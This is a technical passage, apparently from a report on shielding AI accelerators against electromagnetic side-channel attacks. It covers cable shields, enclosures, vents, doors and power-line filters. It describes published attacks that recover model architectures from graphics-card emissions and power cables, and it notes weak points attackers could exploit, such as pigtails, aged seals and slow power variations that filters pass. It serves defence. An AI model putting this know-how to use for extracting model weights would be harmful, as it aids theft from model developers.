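where ρ is the metal's resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency. For copper, the skin depth is about 8.5 millimetres at 60 Hz, 66 micrometres at 1 MHz and 1.3 micrometres at 2.565 GHz, which is close to the clock frequency of the RTX 4090 graphics card. Every skin depth of metal weakens the field by another 8.7 dB.

In a coaxial cable, the signal's magnetic field lies inside the shield and enters the metal from there, so the return current concentrates on the inner surface. Outside interference concentrates on the outer surface. *Crosstalk Between Coaxial Transmission Lines* (1937), another Bell Labs paper, gives this separation as the reason shielding improves with frequency.

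At 60 Hz, a copper tube wall 0.2 millimetres thick is a small fraction of a skin depth, and both currents fill all of it. At 1 MHz the wall is three skin depths thick, so the signal loses 26 dB before reaching the outer surface. At 100 MHz it is 30 skin depths thick, and the loss exceeds 260 dB, leaving a signal far too weak for any receiver to detect. One version of the cable in *Concentric conducting system* relies on this effect. It has three tubes, one inside another, and the middle one serves as the return for two separate signals, one on each of its surfaces. The inventors expected almost no crosstalk, as if the middle tube were two tubes with insulation between them.

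The skin effect also makes exact symmetry less important. At high frequencies, the return current spreads over the inner surface in whatever pattern keeps the field out of the metal, even if the wire is off centre. Schelkunoff found that the position of the wires inside a shield hardly affects the shielding unless they almost touch it. All this assumes an intact shield, as Hranac points out in *Skin Effect and Skin Depth* when explaining how cable-television networks keep their signals inside the cable.

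### Why the return current leaves the shield

Two machines joined by a cable are usually also connected in another way, such as through the earth wires of their mains leads or the metal of a rack. The return current can then take that route instead of the shield. In *Current Return*, a NASA presentation, McCloskey measured how the current divides between the two. The test used 4.8 metres of RG-58, a common thin coaxial cable, with a wire joining the two ends of the shield. The shield had a resistance of 96 milliohms, and the wire had a resistance of 15 milliohms.

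At low frequencies, the current divides according to resistance, so about 86 per cent returns through the wire and only 14 per cent through the shield. But current that goes out along the cable and returns through the wire flows around a wide loop. Whenever it changes, the magnetic field through the loop changes too and induces a voltage that opposes the change. The inductance L of the loop measures the strength of this effect, which grows in proportion to frequency. The path back along the shield encloses hardly any area outside the cable, so as the frequency rises the current moves to the shield. The changeover happens near the shield cut-off frequency,

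f = R / 2πL,

where R is the resistance of the shield and L the inductance of the whole loop that the shield forms with the other route.

With the cable laid out in a single turn, the inductance L was 7.1 microhenries, and the formula gives a cut-off of 2.2 kHz. Allowing for the resistance of the wire lowers this to 2.1 kHz, which is what McCloskey measured. Winding the cable into a coil of about five and a half turns increased the inductance and lowered the measured cut-off to 700 Hz. Milne, in *Ground Voltage and Current Cancellation by Co-axial Cable*, gives 2 kHz as a typical cut-off.

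Heaviside's "perfect protection" therefore fails for slow signals whenever the current has another return path. Some leakage from neural-network hardware is slow, because a chip's power draw may rise and fall only hundreds of times a second as the chip moves from one layer of the network to the next. A shielded cable carrying this current between two earthed machines would not confine it, although it would confine the much faster clock and memory signals.

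One remedy is to connect the shield to the surrounding metalwork at only one end, which leaves the current no other route. Engineers long recommended this for audio and other low-frequency signals. The consultant Keith Armstrong rejects the advice in *Getting the Best EMC from Shielded Cables Up to 2.8 GHz* (In Compliance Magazine), because nearly every cable now also carries radio-frequency noise, which a shield can contain only if it is connected at both ends. Armstrong would instead design the circuits to deal with the low-frequency loops. The case for connecting both ends is at least as strong for a cable leaving an accelerator, since its high-frequency leakage is the part that can spread through a room.

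### Transfer impedance

Engineers rate cable shields by their transfer impedance, the voltage induced on one side of the shield per unit of current on the other side and per metre of cable. For a cable that is short compared with the wavelength,

V = Z × I × length.

If a 2-metre cable has a transfer impedance of 15 milliohms per metre and carries a signal of 10 milliamperes, the voltage along the outside of the shield is 2 m × 15 mΩ/m × 10 mA = 0.3 millivolts. That voltage drives a current along the outside of the cable and back through whatever else connects the two ends. If this outer circuit has an impedance of 150 ohms, the current is 2 microamperes, which is 5,000 times (74 dB) smaller than the signal.

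Oakley's *Surface Transfer Impedance Measurements* (1969) defines transfer impedance by sending a current along the outside of the shield and measuring the voltage inside. Copper Mountain Technologies' *Understanding Shielding Effectiveness* (2023) does the reverse, with the current inside. Schelkunoff, who introduced the term, showed that both directions give the same value. A manufacturer's test of how well a cable blocks outside interference therefore also measures how much of a secret signal leaks from it.

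For direct current, the transfer impedance is simply the resistance R of a metre of shield. For a solid tube of thickness t, Schelkunoff derived how it changes with frequency:

Z / R = u / √(cosh u − cos u), with u = 2t/δ.

For the 0.2-millimetre copper tube, Z is 98 per cent of R at 100 kHz, 42 per cent at 1 MHz and 0.2 per cent at 10 MHz. Oakley's measurements on cables with cupro-nickel outer tubes agreed very closely with the formula.

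Most cables have to bend, so they use braid or foil instead of a solid tube. The table gives typical values from *Cable Shield Transfer Impedance* and *Cable Shielding*, two pages of the online engineering reference RF Essentials. The values are not measurements of particular cables, so they are better for ranking shields than for designing one.

| Shield | Usual transfer impedance (milliohms per metre) | At 100 MHz (milliohms per metre) | Shielding (dB) |
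|---|---|---|---|
| Solid tube | under 1 | lower still | over 100 |
| Double braid | 1–5 | 1–10 | – |
| Foil and braid | 2–10 | 1–10 | 80–90 |
| Foil alone | – | – | 50–60 |
| Single braid | 5–20 | 10–100 if dense, 50–500 at 80 per cent coverage | 30–80 |

Foil covers the cable completely, but a 25-micrometre aluminium foil is thinner than the skin depth below about 10 MHz, so the currents on its two surfaces still mix. Braid is thicker but has holes. *MIL-HDBK-419A*, a US military handbook, gives the normal coverage of a single braid as 60 to 95 per cent and rates braid as poor against magnetic fields.

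### How real cables leak

The signal's magnetic field reaches through the holes in a braid and induces a voltage on the other side. This voltage is proportional to how fast the field changes, so it grows with frequency, while leakage through the metal itself shrinks. In Oakley's measurements, the transfer impedance of closed tubes kept falling as frequency rose, while that of single braids with 85 to 90 per cent coverage eventually increased.

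In a braided shield, the currents on the inner and outer surfaces can't be treated as separate, because the weave exposes each strand to both the core and the outside. Electronics World's *The Nature of Shielding* (2019) makes this point but extends it to solid tubes, where it predicts high-frequency current on both surfaces. Oakley's measurements on solid tubes support Schelkunoff's theory instead.

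A shield can also deteriorate with age, so one that passed its test on delivery may later leak without any visible hole. Oakley tested a television cable shielded with overlapped copper tape under a copper braid. When new, the shield behaved like a closed tube. After a few days in a hot, damp oven, an oxide film had formed between the overlapping faces of the tape, and the transfer impedance rose with frequency as it does in a shield with gaps. Engineers had already seen the same effect in the field, where radiation increased noticeably near a short length of cable with a damaged jacket.

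A second layer of shielding helps because a current has to get through both. According to Schelkunoff, the transfer impedance of two layers in contact is the product of their separate transfer impedances, divided by the sum of the impedances of the two surfaces that face each other. Separating the layers slightly should help further, because the inductance of the gap increases the divisor. Some engineering guides claim that a film of insulation between two braids improves the shielding by 10 to 30 dB.

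Armstrong tested this on military-style cables with up to four layers of braid, at frequencies from 100 MHz to 2.8 GHz, and found that the film made the shielding worse. Schelkunoff's rule requires separated layers to be connected at intervals much shorter than a wavelength, which is 30 centimetres at 1 GHz, but Armstrong's layers touched only at the ends of the cable. The best cable tested had three braids in contact along their full length, and above 1 GHz its leakage was too small for the equipment to detect.

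The most common mistake is at the ends of the cable. A shield should join the metal connector all the way round, but installers often twist the end of the braid into a short wire, called a pigtail, and attach that instead. All the shield's current must then pass through one thin wire. A wire 2 centimetres long has an inductance of roughly 20 nanohenries, which gives it an impedance of about 12.6 ohms at 100 MHz. The 2 metres of cable in the example above have a total transfer impedance of 0.03 ohms, so the pigtail can leak more than 400 times as much as the cable.

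Measurements confirm that pigtails greatly reduce shielding, although the amount depends on the test method. Figures from a UK defence standard, which Armstrong reproduces, show that a 5-millimetre pigtail worsens shielding by 10 to 20 dB between 1 MHz and 1 GHz, and a 20-millimetre one by up to 30 dB. A 1991 study of a 25-pin computer connector found a shielding loss of 20 dB at 1 kHz and 75 dB at 100 MHz. In Armstrong's own tests, a pigtail on an inner braid changed the shielding by up to 20 dB in either direction, depending on the frequency, even though the outer braid was always clamped all the way round.

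### Current on the outside

Armstrong has also seen test results in which a shielded cable with pigtails emitted more between 50 and 500 MHz than the same cable would have without a shield. This can happen because the voltage across the pigtail drives common-mode current along the outside of the shield, which makes the whole cable an antenna. In terms of Ampère's law, a circle around the cable no longer encloses equal and opposite currents.

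A very small common-mode current can radiate as strongly as a much larger signal current. For two wires a distance d apart and much shorter than a wavelength λ, a common-mode current radiates a field about λ/(2πd) times as strong as equal and opposite currents of the same size. At 50 MHz and a spacing of 2 millimetres, this factor is nearly 500, so one microampere of common-mode current radiates about as much as half a milliampere of signal flowing out and back along the pair.

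Equipment can put current on the outside of a cable's shield, and a better cable does not prevent this. The metal that serves as a circuit's ground has some inductance, so its voltage fluctuates as the circuit switches. If the shield connects to this ground, the fluctuating voltage drives current along the shield's outer surface. Connecting the shield around its full circumference to a metal case, where the cable passes through, lets currents from inside the case return along the case's inner surface instead of flowing onto the outside of the shield.

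### From a cable to a board and a rack

Circuit boards can keep the return current close to the signal without a tube. Designers run a track directly above a continuous sheet of copper, called a ground plane, and at high frequencies the return current flows in the part of the sheet just beneath the track. If a track 5 centimetres long lies 0.2 millimetres above the plane, the current loop has an area of 0.1 square centimetres, compared with 5 square centimetres if the current returned through another track 1 centimetre away. The near field of a small loop is proportional to its area, so the plane reduces the field by a factor of 50, or 34 dB.

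This works only if the plane is unbroken, and McCloskey advises designers never to run a track across a split in it, because the return current would have to detour around the split. As in a cable, it also works only above a certain frequency. At low frequencies, resistance determines where the return current flows in the plane (Bogatin, 2023), and the current spreads out instead of staying under the track.

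In a rack, the shield has to stay closed from one machine's case to the next, including at the connectors. Even a room built for secrecy can start to leak if it is neglected. Armstrong ran his tests in a former TEMPEST chamber that had long served as a storeroom, and he first had to repair two leaks, one from corroded contact strips around the door and one from a telephone wire that someone had brought in without a filter.

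The exact cancellation, however, does not carry over to an accelerator. *The Electromagnetic Theory of Coaxial Transmission Lines and Cylindrical Shields* describes its problem as ideally suited to mathematics because the conductors fit cylindrical coordinates. A chip has many current loops that differ in size and direction and share supply and ground connections. Placing supply and return conductors close together reduces their combined field, but no designer can give every wire its own concentric return. Close to the chip's surface, where attackers have recovered weights, a sensor can still pick up the nearest loops because the fields of different loops cancel only farther away.

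A single decibel figure also means less for a chip than for a cable. Schelkunoff warned that a shield reduces an arbitrary field by different ratios at different points outside it. He obtained a single figure by treating a pair of wires as the source of one simple field pattern. A chip does not produce such a pattern, so a cable's rating cannot predict how much the same metal would weaken an accelerator's emissions.

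Espenschied and Affel faced a similar limit where their cable ended. Long lines needed amplifiers at intervals, and inside an amplifier the currents no longer shared an axis. *Concentric conducting system* proposes putting each amplifier in its own sheet-metal room or enclosure.

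## How a metal enclosure weakens fields and where its openings leak

A metal enclosure can confine fields even when the currents inside do not share an axis, so it suits a chip, a server or a whole room. When a field from inside reaches the wall, it drives currents in the metal, and these create fields of their own that largely cancel the original one outside. Engineers rate an enclosure by its shielding effectiveness (SE), which compares the field strength at the same place with and without it:

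SE = 20 log₁₀ (field without the enclosure / field with it).

### Reflection and absorption

The usual calculation of shielding effectiveness (SE) adds three terms, SE = R + A + C. R is the loss by reflection at the two surfaces of the metal, A is the loss by absorption inside it, and C is a correction for waves that bounce back and forth between the surfaces.

A wave reflects strongly when it meets a material whose impedance is very different from its own. A wave's impedance is the ratio of its electric field to its magnetic field, which is 377 ohms in air far from the source. The impedance of copper at 1 MHz is about 0.0004 ohms, so copper reflects nearly all of the wave, and the reflection loss R is 108 dB. Close to a loop of current, the magnetic field is much stronger relative to the electric field, so the wave impedance is lower. Thirty centimetres from a small loop, it is only about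 2.4 ohms at 1 MHz, and R falls to 64 dB. At the same distance, R is 22 dB at 60 Hz.

Absorption depends on how many skin depths of metal the wave has to cross:

A = 8.69 × thickness / skin depth.

A copper sheet 0.5 millimetres thick absorbs 8.69 × 0.5 / 8.5 = 0.5 dB at 60 Hz, where the skin depth is 8.5 millimetres. At 1 MHz, the skin depth is 66 micrometres and the same sheet absorbs 66 dB.

The correction C matters only when absorption is below about 10 dB. In a thin sheet at low frequency, a wave that reflects from the far surface loses almost nothing on its way back. It then reflects again and adds to what gets through. For the 0.5-millimetre sheet at 60 Hz, C is about −16 dB, which cancels most of the reflection loss. Against a loop 30 centimetres away, the sheet provides only about 7 dB of shielding at 60 Hz, compared with 130 dB at 1 MHz.

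A very thin layer of metal is enough to reflect most of the energy in radio waves from a distant source. *MIL-HDBK-419A* gives a calculated shielding effectiveness of 62 dB at 1 GHz for a copper film 0.1 micrometres thick, although the film absorbs less than half a decibel.

These formulas treat the shield as an infinite flat sheet. Ron Brewer points out in the trade magazine *Interference Technology* that they ignore the size of the enclosure and are inaccurate at low frequencies, where the enclosure is small compared with the wavelength. At 1 MHz the wavelength is 300 metres, so the low-frequency figures for a server or a room are rough.

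### Slow magnetic fields

Copper weakens a magnetic field only through the opposing currents that the field induces while it changes. The more slowly the field changes, the weaker these currents are, and a steady field passes through a copper wall undiminished.

Thin copper weakens magnetic fields less at low frequencies, which matters for the slow changes in an accelerator's power draw. According to *MIL-HDBK-419A*, copper 0.25 millimetres thick weakens the magnetic field of a nearby loop by 98 dB at 1 MHz but by only 25 dB at 1 kHz.

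Steel and iron also stop the field in a second way. Their magnetic permeability is hundreds of times that of copper, so the field tends to run along inside the wall instead of crossing it. High permeability also shortens the skin depth, but it raises the metal's impedance, which reduces reflection, so a thin sheet of iron can be worse than copper at low frequencies. At 1 kHz, 0.25 millimetres of iron provides 15 dB, which is 10 dB less than the same thickness of copper. But at 60 Hz, 7.6 millimetres of iron provides 99 dB, compared with 30 dB for the same thickness of copper.

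Alloys such as mu-metal have a permeability of up to 80,000, compared with about 1,000 for iron. But bending, machining or dropping the metal can spoil its permeability, and restoring it typically takes two hours in a furnace at about 1,100 °C. A strong field can also saturate the alloy, magnetising it so fully that it can divert little more of the field. To prevent this, engineers add a layer of a less permeable metal that saturates at a higher field strength. This layer goes on the side facing the strong field, which would be the inside of a box around a high-current accelerator.

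Commercial shielded rooms have the same weakness at low frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026) is rated at 100 dB or more for radio waves up to 40 GHz, but at 56 dB for magnetic fields at 14 kHz and 20 dB at 1 kHz. Lasitter's *Construction and Evaluation of a Prototype Electromagnetically Shielded Room* describes a room that a US Navy laboratory built from thin sheet metal with continuously soldered seams. The lowest figure it reports for the room is 65 dB, also at 14 kHz.

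Distance makes up for much of this. At 1 kHz the near field of a small loop extends almost 50 kilometres, so its magnetic field falls with the cube of distance throughout the building and its surroundings. Moving a sensor from 30 centimetres to 3 metres away weakens the field it receives by 60 dB, far more than the 20 dB from the wall. Low-frequency magnetic leakage is therefore mainly a concern when someone can place a sensor close to the outside of the shield.

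### Slots and seams

Above about 1 MHz, the walls of nearly any metal box sturdy enough to hold equipment are thick enough to block fields, and most of the leakage comes through the openings. The calculated attenuation for 0.25 millimetres of copper at 100 MHz is more than 400 dB, which no real enclosure approaches. According to *MIL-HDBK-419A*, 40 dB is fairly easy to reach with a single shield above 100 kHz, 70 dB requires careful construction, and higher values, up to 120 dB, normally require a double shield.

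An opening's leakage depends mainly on its length, not its area. Currents on the inner surface have to detour around a slot that lies across their path. The detour creates a voltage between the slot's edges, which makes the slot radiate like an antenna. The detour grows with the slot's length but hardly changes with its width, so a gap between a case and its lid that is only a few hundredths of a millimetre wide can leak badly if it is several centimetres long. A slot parallel to the current leaks much less, but the currents in a box full of circuits run in many directions.

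A common estimate for a slot of length L at wavelength λ is

SE = 20 log₁₀ (λ / 2L).

At 2.565 GHz, near the RTX 4090's clock frequency, the wavelength is 11.7 centimetres and a 1-centimetre slot leaves about 15 dB of shielding. At 5 GHz the same slot leaves 9.5 dB. The estimated shielding falls to zero when the slot is half a wavelength long, which is 5.8 centimetres at the card's clock frequency. This is why ventilated panels have many small round holes instead of a few long slots.

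The estimate applies to a single slot in a thin wall, with the source some distance behind it. Several slots close together leak more than one, and a cable or heatsink just behind a slot can drive more energy through it.

A seam between two panels behaves like a row of slots, because current crosses only where the metal surfaces touch. In a bolted joint, that may be only near the screws. *MIL-HDBK-419A* compares an aluminium joint at 200 MHz with and without a gasket of knitted metal mesh. Without the gasket, the joint was about 12 dB worse with screws 2.5 centimetres apart and about 30 dB worse with screws 25 centimetres apart. The 18 dB difference is close to the 20 dB that the slot formula predicts for a slot ten times as long.

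Paint and anodising, the hard oxide finish on many aluminium computer cases, do not conduct, so builders have to remove them wherever two panels meet. Welding the whole seam avoids this problem, but then replacing a failed accelerator would mean cutting the weld open. Server cases and racks therefore need lids and doors that open, and these need gaskets.

Windows need a conducting layer, either a fine metal mesh or a thin coating on the glass, connected to the frame all the way round. A copper mesh with 22 wires to the inch reduced radio waves by 118 dB at 200 kHz and 80 dB at 100 MHz. It reduced the magnetic field of a nearby loop by only 43 dB at 1 MHz. Such a mesh also blocks at least 15 to 20 per cent of the light. An accelerator rack does not need a window, so the easiest solution is to leave it out.

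### Resonance inside the box

At some frequencies, a badly sealed box can also emit more than the same equipment would in the open. Waves reflect from the walls, and when a whole number of half-wavelengths fits between them, the reflections reinforce each other and the field inside builds up. If a slot lies where the field is strong, the box may leak much more than the slot formula predicts.

Most common shielded rooms have resonances between 20 and 300 MHz, according to the engineering association IEEE. Smaller boxes resonate at higher frequencies. An empty server case 45 centimetres wide, 80 deep and 9 high has its first resonance at about 380 MHz and well over a hundred more below 2.565 GHz. Any frequency in the gigahertz range is therefore close to a resonance. The boards and heatsinks in a real server shift the resonances and absorb some of the energy. Designers can absorb more by lining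 part of the case with a lossy material.

### Letting air through

Air has to pass through the shield to carry heat away, and a hole large enough for the air would let gigahertz signals out. The solution is a waveguide below cut-off, a metal tube too narrow for waves of a given frequency to travel through. A wave can travel along a rectangular tube only if at least half a wavelength fits across its wider side. At lower frequencies, the field dies away exponentially along the tube. For a tube of width a and length L, the cut-off frequency and the loss below it are

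f_c = c / 2a and SE = 27.3 × (L / a) × √(1 − (f / f_c)²),

where c is the speed of light. A honeycomb vent is a panel made of many such tubes side by side. For one cell 6 millimetres wide and 25 deep, the cut-off is about 25 GHz, and well below it the loss is 27.3 × 25 / 6 = 114 dB. The cells are really hexagonal, so the rectangular formula is an approximation. The table compares this cell with slots of three lengths.

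| Frequency | 5 cm slot (dB) | 1 cm slot (dB) | 1 mm slot (dB) | One honeycomb cell (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 30 | 44 | 64 | 114 |
| 1 GHz | 10 | 24 | 44 | 114 |
| 2.565 GHz | 1 | 15 | 35 | 113 |
| 5 GHz | 0 | 9.5 | 30 | 111 |
| 10 GHz | 0 | 4 | 24 | 104 |

The cell shields so much better because it is about four times as deep as it is wide. A hole of the same width in a thin sheet would leak like a slot.

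A whole panel shields less well than a single cell. A vent 30 centimetres square has about 2,500 of these cells. If their leaks combine with random phases, the panel loses 10 log₁₀ 2,500 = 34 dB compared with one cell, leaving 80 dB. If the leaks add in phase, the loss doubles to 68 dB, leaving 46 dB. Measurements in *MIL-HDBK-419A* suggest that 46 dB is not too pessimistic. A steel honeycomb with cells 3.2 millimetres wide and 12.7 millimetres deep should reach 109 dB per cell, but the panel measured between 45 and 57 dB from 100 kHz to 2.2 GHz. Cells leaking in phase could explain the gap, as could poor contact between the cells or around the frame.

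The vents also take up space. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a US Navy handbook from the Naval Facilities Engineering Command, advises keeping the air below 1,000 feet per minute, or about 5 metres per second, to limit noise. At that speed, a vent 30 centimetres square lets in enough air to remove about 8 kilowatts of heat, the output of ten 800-watt chips, if the air warms by 15 °C. The enclosure also needs a second vent to let the air out.

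Nothing metal may run through the tube without touching its wall, because an insulated wire inside the tube would form a coaxial line, which has no cut-off and so would carry signals out at any frequency.

### What attenuation costs an attacker

Each decibel of shielding can increase the number of traces an attacker needs. In correlation analysis at a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the right guess has a correlation of about √SNR with the recordings, while chance agreement from wrong guesses shrinks as 1/√N over N traces. The right guess stands out once its correlation is several times larger than that, so the number of traces needed is

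N ≈ k / SNR,

where k is a constant, perhaps 20. If a shield divides the signal-to-noise ratio by 10^(dB/10), the attacker needs 10^(dB/10) times as many traces, or 100 times as many for every 20 dB.

Horvath and colleagues recorded 2 million traces from a metre away, which would take about six hours at 100 traces per second. With 20 dB more shielding, getting the same result would take 23 days, and with 40 dB more, it would take over six years. A company may replace its model within a year, so even modest shielding can make an attack too slow to be useful.

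But the formula holds only when noise from outside the shield dominates. Suppose that at the attacker's antenna, noise from the chip's other circuits is 30 dB stronger than all other noise. The first 30 dB of shielding then only doubles the number of traces the attacker needs, and multiplying that number by 100 takes 50 dB in total. A defender who does not know which noise dominates should not count on the full benefit.

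The attacker can also make up for some of the enclosure's attenuation by moving closer or using a larger antenna. They can choose which frequency to record, so the enclosure should be judged by its lowest attenuation at any frequency that carries useful leakage.

Some errors favour the defender. Averaging helps the attacker only if the traces line up, which is harder over weeks of recording because temperatures drift and workloads change. A long attack could therefore be much harder than the formula suggests.

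At a high signal-to-noise ratio, the relation fails in the other direction. The number of traces is then closer to proportional to 1 + 1/SNR, so lowering the ratio from 100 to 1, a 20 dB reduction, only about doubles the number of traces.

The protection that a given attenuation provides therefore depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker may get only one recording of a user's prompt, so a shield may be enough if it makes the signal in that recording too weak to recover. The architecture is at the other extreme, because a model repeats the same layers in every run. A hundred of ModelSpy's 0.12-second recordings last 12 seconds, and 10,000 last 20 minutes. If an observer could align them, 40 dB of extra shielding would do little to hide the architecture, although it might protect the weights.

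### Testing an enclosure

Testers measure the signal between a transmitter and a receiver a fixed distance apart, first in the open and then with the wall of the enclosure between them. The difference in decibels is the shielding effectiveness. Testers use loop antennas for low-frequency magnetic fields and other types for radio waves, and they move the receiver along seams and door edges to find the worst leak.

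The best-known test procedure is standard 299 (IEEE, 2006), which covers frequencies from 9 kHz to 18 GHz and enclosures at least 2 metres long in every direction. A typical server rack is only about 60 centimetres wide, so it falls under a companion standard, 299.1 (IEEE, 2013), for boxes between 10 centimetres and 2 metres. Small boxes are tested separately because they pose very different problems, partly because a normal antenna may not fit inside. IEEE now lists both standards as inactive and has no project under way to revise 299. A more recent method, ASTM International's *Test Method for Electromagnetic Shielding Effectiveness of Durable Rigid Wall Relocatable Structures* (2021), is for movable shelters.

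An enclosure can pass a shielding test that leaves out the frequencies that matter. Under IEEE Standard 299, the owner of the enclosure chooses the test frequencies. MIL-STD-285, a US military method from 1956, goes no higher than 400 MHz unless the buyer asks for more. The test in the US National Security Agency's specification NSA 65-6 includes 1 GHz and 10 GHz but nothing in between, and many accelerators have clocks that run between 1 and 3 GHz. Because the effects of slots and resonances vary sharply with frequency, a room could pass at both points and still leak at 2.5 GHz. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command recommends adding any frequencies that concern the occupants and sweeping a receiver continuously along the seams.

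Builders should test the shielding before they cover the walls, because a leak behind finished plasterboard is expensive to find and repair. For large rooms, the Navy handbook recommends first building a test cube about 2.4 metres on each side, with an example of every kind of seam, door and vent. Contractors then have to show that their methods work before they start on the room itself.

### Doors and gaskets that age

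Doors are the weakest part of most shielded rooms because they are the largest openings and daily use wears out their seals. *Study of EMI/RFI Seals on Shielded-Enclosure Personnel Access Doors* (Axford, 1982) describes three kinds of door seal that the US Army tested in 1981: two strips of metal mesh, two rows of springy copper-alloy fingers, and a knife edge that slides into a groove lined with similar fingers. All three doors were supposed to provide 80 dB of shielding from 150 kHz to 10 GHz. As delivered, only the knife-edge door reached 80 dB at every point, and it did so only at 200 kHz. All three failed at 2.5 GHz.

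The Army laboratory then left the doors without maintenance for four months, opening them only once or twice a week. Shielding at 200 kHz fell by an average of 10 dB or more on all three. The mesh had flattened and no longer pressed firmly against the frame, and a residue had formed on the metal fingers. Cleaning and lubricating the fingers brought the two doors that had them back well above 80 dB at 200 kHz, though the effect at 2.5 GHz was less clear. The mesh responded poorly to cleaning, and Axford expected it to need replacing at least once a year.

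Water reduced the shielding of all three doors, even when lubricant covered their contact fingers. On the mesh doors, the worst leak was consistently along the sill on the latch side, where the door closed less firmly and people tracked in dirt.

Bolted walls also deteriorate as joints loosen and metal surfaces oxidise. Naval Facilities Engineering Command cites tests in which bolted rooms lost 15 to 20 dB of shielding in three years under ideal laboratory conditions. It adds that in worse conditions, losing 40 dB within six months to a year "would not be unusual", especially around doors. By the formula for traces, a 40 dB loss could reduce the number of traces needed for an attack from outside by a factor of up to 10,000. A room that began at 100 dB would still have 60 dB, but a rack that began at 50 dB would have almost no shielding left.

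Welded rooms keep their shielding much longer, but their doors still need maintenance. The Navy handbook calls for it about once a month on knife-edge doors and twice a year on doors with compressed fingers. Busy entrances often have two shielded doors, separated by a small lobby and interlocked so that one is always closed. Builders can also leave wire loops under the floor so staff can check for new leaks years later without taking the floor up.

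## Power, cooling and data lines that cross the shield

The lines that supply an accelerator with electricity, coolant and data can also carry signals out through the shield. A wire that passes through a hole in the shield picks up the field inside. Current then flows along the wire to the outside, where the wire acts as an antenna.

If a wall provides 100 dB of shielding and a 75 MHz signal has a strength of 1 millivolt per metre inside, the field just outside the intact wall is 0.01 microvolts per metre. Suppose an insulated wire then passes through the wall, with a metre of it on each side. Both halves are efficient antennas, because a metre is a quarter of a wavelength at 75 MHz. The inner half picks up about 0.6 millivolts, which drives about 9 microamperes through the wire, and the outer half produces a field of about 50 microvolts per metre 10 metres away. That is 5,000 times the field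 just outside the intact wall, so the wire reduces the effective shielding from 100 dB to 26 dB. Reflections in a real room would change these figures, but most of the leakage would still come from the wire.

USACE's *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a guide specification from the US Army Corps of Engineers, calls for a filter on every line that enters a shielded enclosure, even those unrelated to the computers, such as lines for lighting, fire alarms and ventilation controls. It also advises designers to use as few such lines as possible.

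### A magnetic sensor on a power cable

A power cable carries a signal even if it picks up nothing from the room, because its current rises and falls with the accelerator's work. Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered the architecture of unfamiliar networks from a single run, using a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimetres from a graphics card's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2021; USENIX Security 2022).

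On an Nvidia Titan V, the attack matched 96.8 per cent of the signal's samples to the right operation. It recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks, the largest of which had 514 operations. The 96.8 per cent figure is weighted towards convolutions, the main operation in image networks, which made up about three-quarters of the samples and which the attack nearly always recognised. It recognised little more than half of the samples from some rarer operations.

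The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the numbers in the calculation, so the attack did not recover weights. The attack needed a batch of inputs large enough to keep the card busy, and reference recordings from a similar card. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 94 per cent when the training data excluded the target's model of card. The sensor had to be very close to the cable, probably because the cable carries current both to and from the card, and the two fields nearly cancel farther away. Cables from neighbouring cards did not interfere if they were more than 7 millimetres apart.

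Later work removed some of these limits. ModelSpy, described earlier, recovers architectures from several metres away using the card's own emissions. *Energon* (2025) examined transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the Nvidia A40, a datacentre card. The card's power traces varied with the number of layers and attention heads, the units that relate the words in a text to one another. These differences can help an attacker identify which of several known models is running, an easier task than reconstructing an unknown one.

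### How a power-line filter works

A power-line filter lets mains current in and stops higher-frequency currents from getting out. The simplest kind has an inductor and a capacitor for each wire. The inductor, a coil in series with the wire, has an impedance of 2πfL, which rises with frequency, so it hardly affects a 60 Hz current but strongly opposes a high-frequency one. The capacitor connects the wire to the metal wall. Its impedance, 1/(2πfC), falls as the frequency rises, so most of the high-frequency current that gets through the inductor flows onto the wall and back to its source along the inner surface.

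Well above the filter's cut-off frequency f₀, one inductor and one capacitor together reduce a signal by about

40 log₁₀ (f / f₀) dB, where f₀ = 1 / 2π√(LC).

A filter made of a 1 millihenry inductor and a 10 microfarad capacitor has a resonant frequency f₀ of 1.6 kHz and a loss of 38 dB at 14 kHz. Three such pairs in a row provide about 113 dB at that frequency in theory. USACE recommends 100 dB from 14 kHz to 10 GHz for secure communications, on the neutral wire as well as the live ones.

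The filter has to be part of the wall, because the clean wire leaving a filter in the middle of the room would pick up the field again on its way out. In the USACE design, a metal plate divides the filter's housing into two compartments. Each filter's case joins this plate without a gap, and its terminals pass through holes to the other side, so the clean wire is never exposed to the field inside. The capacitor's connection to the wall also has to be very short. A lead 2 centimetres long has an impedance of about 126 ohms at 1 GHz, which would keep most of the high-frequency current on the wire. Feedthrough capacitors avoid this lead because the wire runs through the middle of the capacitor and the outer plate joins the wall all the way round, much like the shield of a coaxial cable.

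A filter's rating can be misleading because the loss depends on the impedances connected to its two ends (*Performance analysis of a power network Counter-TEMPEST filter in realistic cabling scenarios*). Manufacturers usually test with 50 ohms at each end, but most real power lines have different impedances. In early tests on installed military filters, the loss between 14 kHz and several megahertz was 20 to 30 dB below the required 100 dB.

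The load current matters too, because it magnetises the inductor's core, and a saturated core provides much less inductance. USACE distinguishes between "W" filters, which makers test under load only from 100 kHz to 20 MHz, and "X" filters, which also meet their rating at full load below 100 kHz but usually weigh two to three times as much. Computers and their backup supplies draw current in uneven pulses, which heat a filter more than a smooth current does. For such loads, USACE recommends using filters at half their rated current unless a transformer separates the filter from the load.

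Filters are available for almost any supply. The trade magazine Power Systems Design describes a range from 16 amperes, for a single power inlet, to 4,800 amperes, for a whole building. At 480 volts, a three-phase supply of 4,800 amperes delivers about 4 megawatts. Filters produce heat, take up floor space and leak current through their capacitors. A large inductor lowers the supply voltage under load, but a smaller one needs a larger capacitor to keep the same cut-off frequency, which increases the leakage current.

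### What the filter has to let through

If a computer's power demand varies at a frequency f_m, its mains current is roughly proportional to

(1 + m cos 2πf_m t) × cos 2π60t,

where m is the relative size of the variation. Multiplied out, this contains the frequencies 60 Hz, 60 − f_m and 60 + f_m. A variation at 0.4 Hz therefore appears at 59.6 and 60.4 Hz, and no practical filter can remove those while letting 60 Hz through. The three-stage filter above would pass variations of up to several hundred hertz. Between there and 14 kHz its loss rises steadily, but the USACE recommendation sets no minimum.

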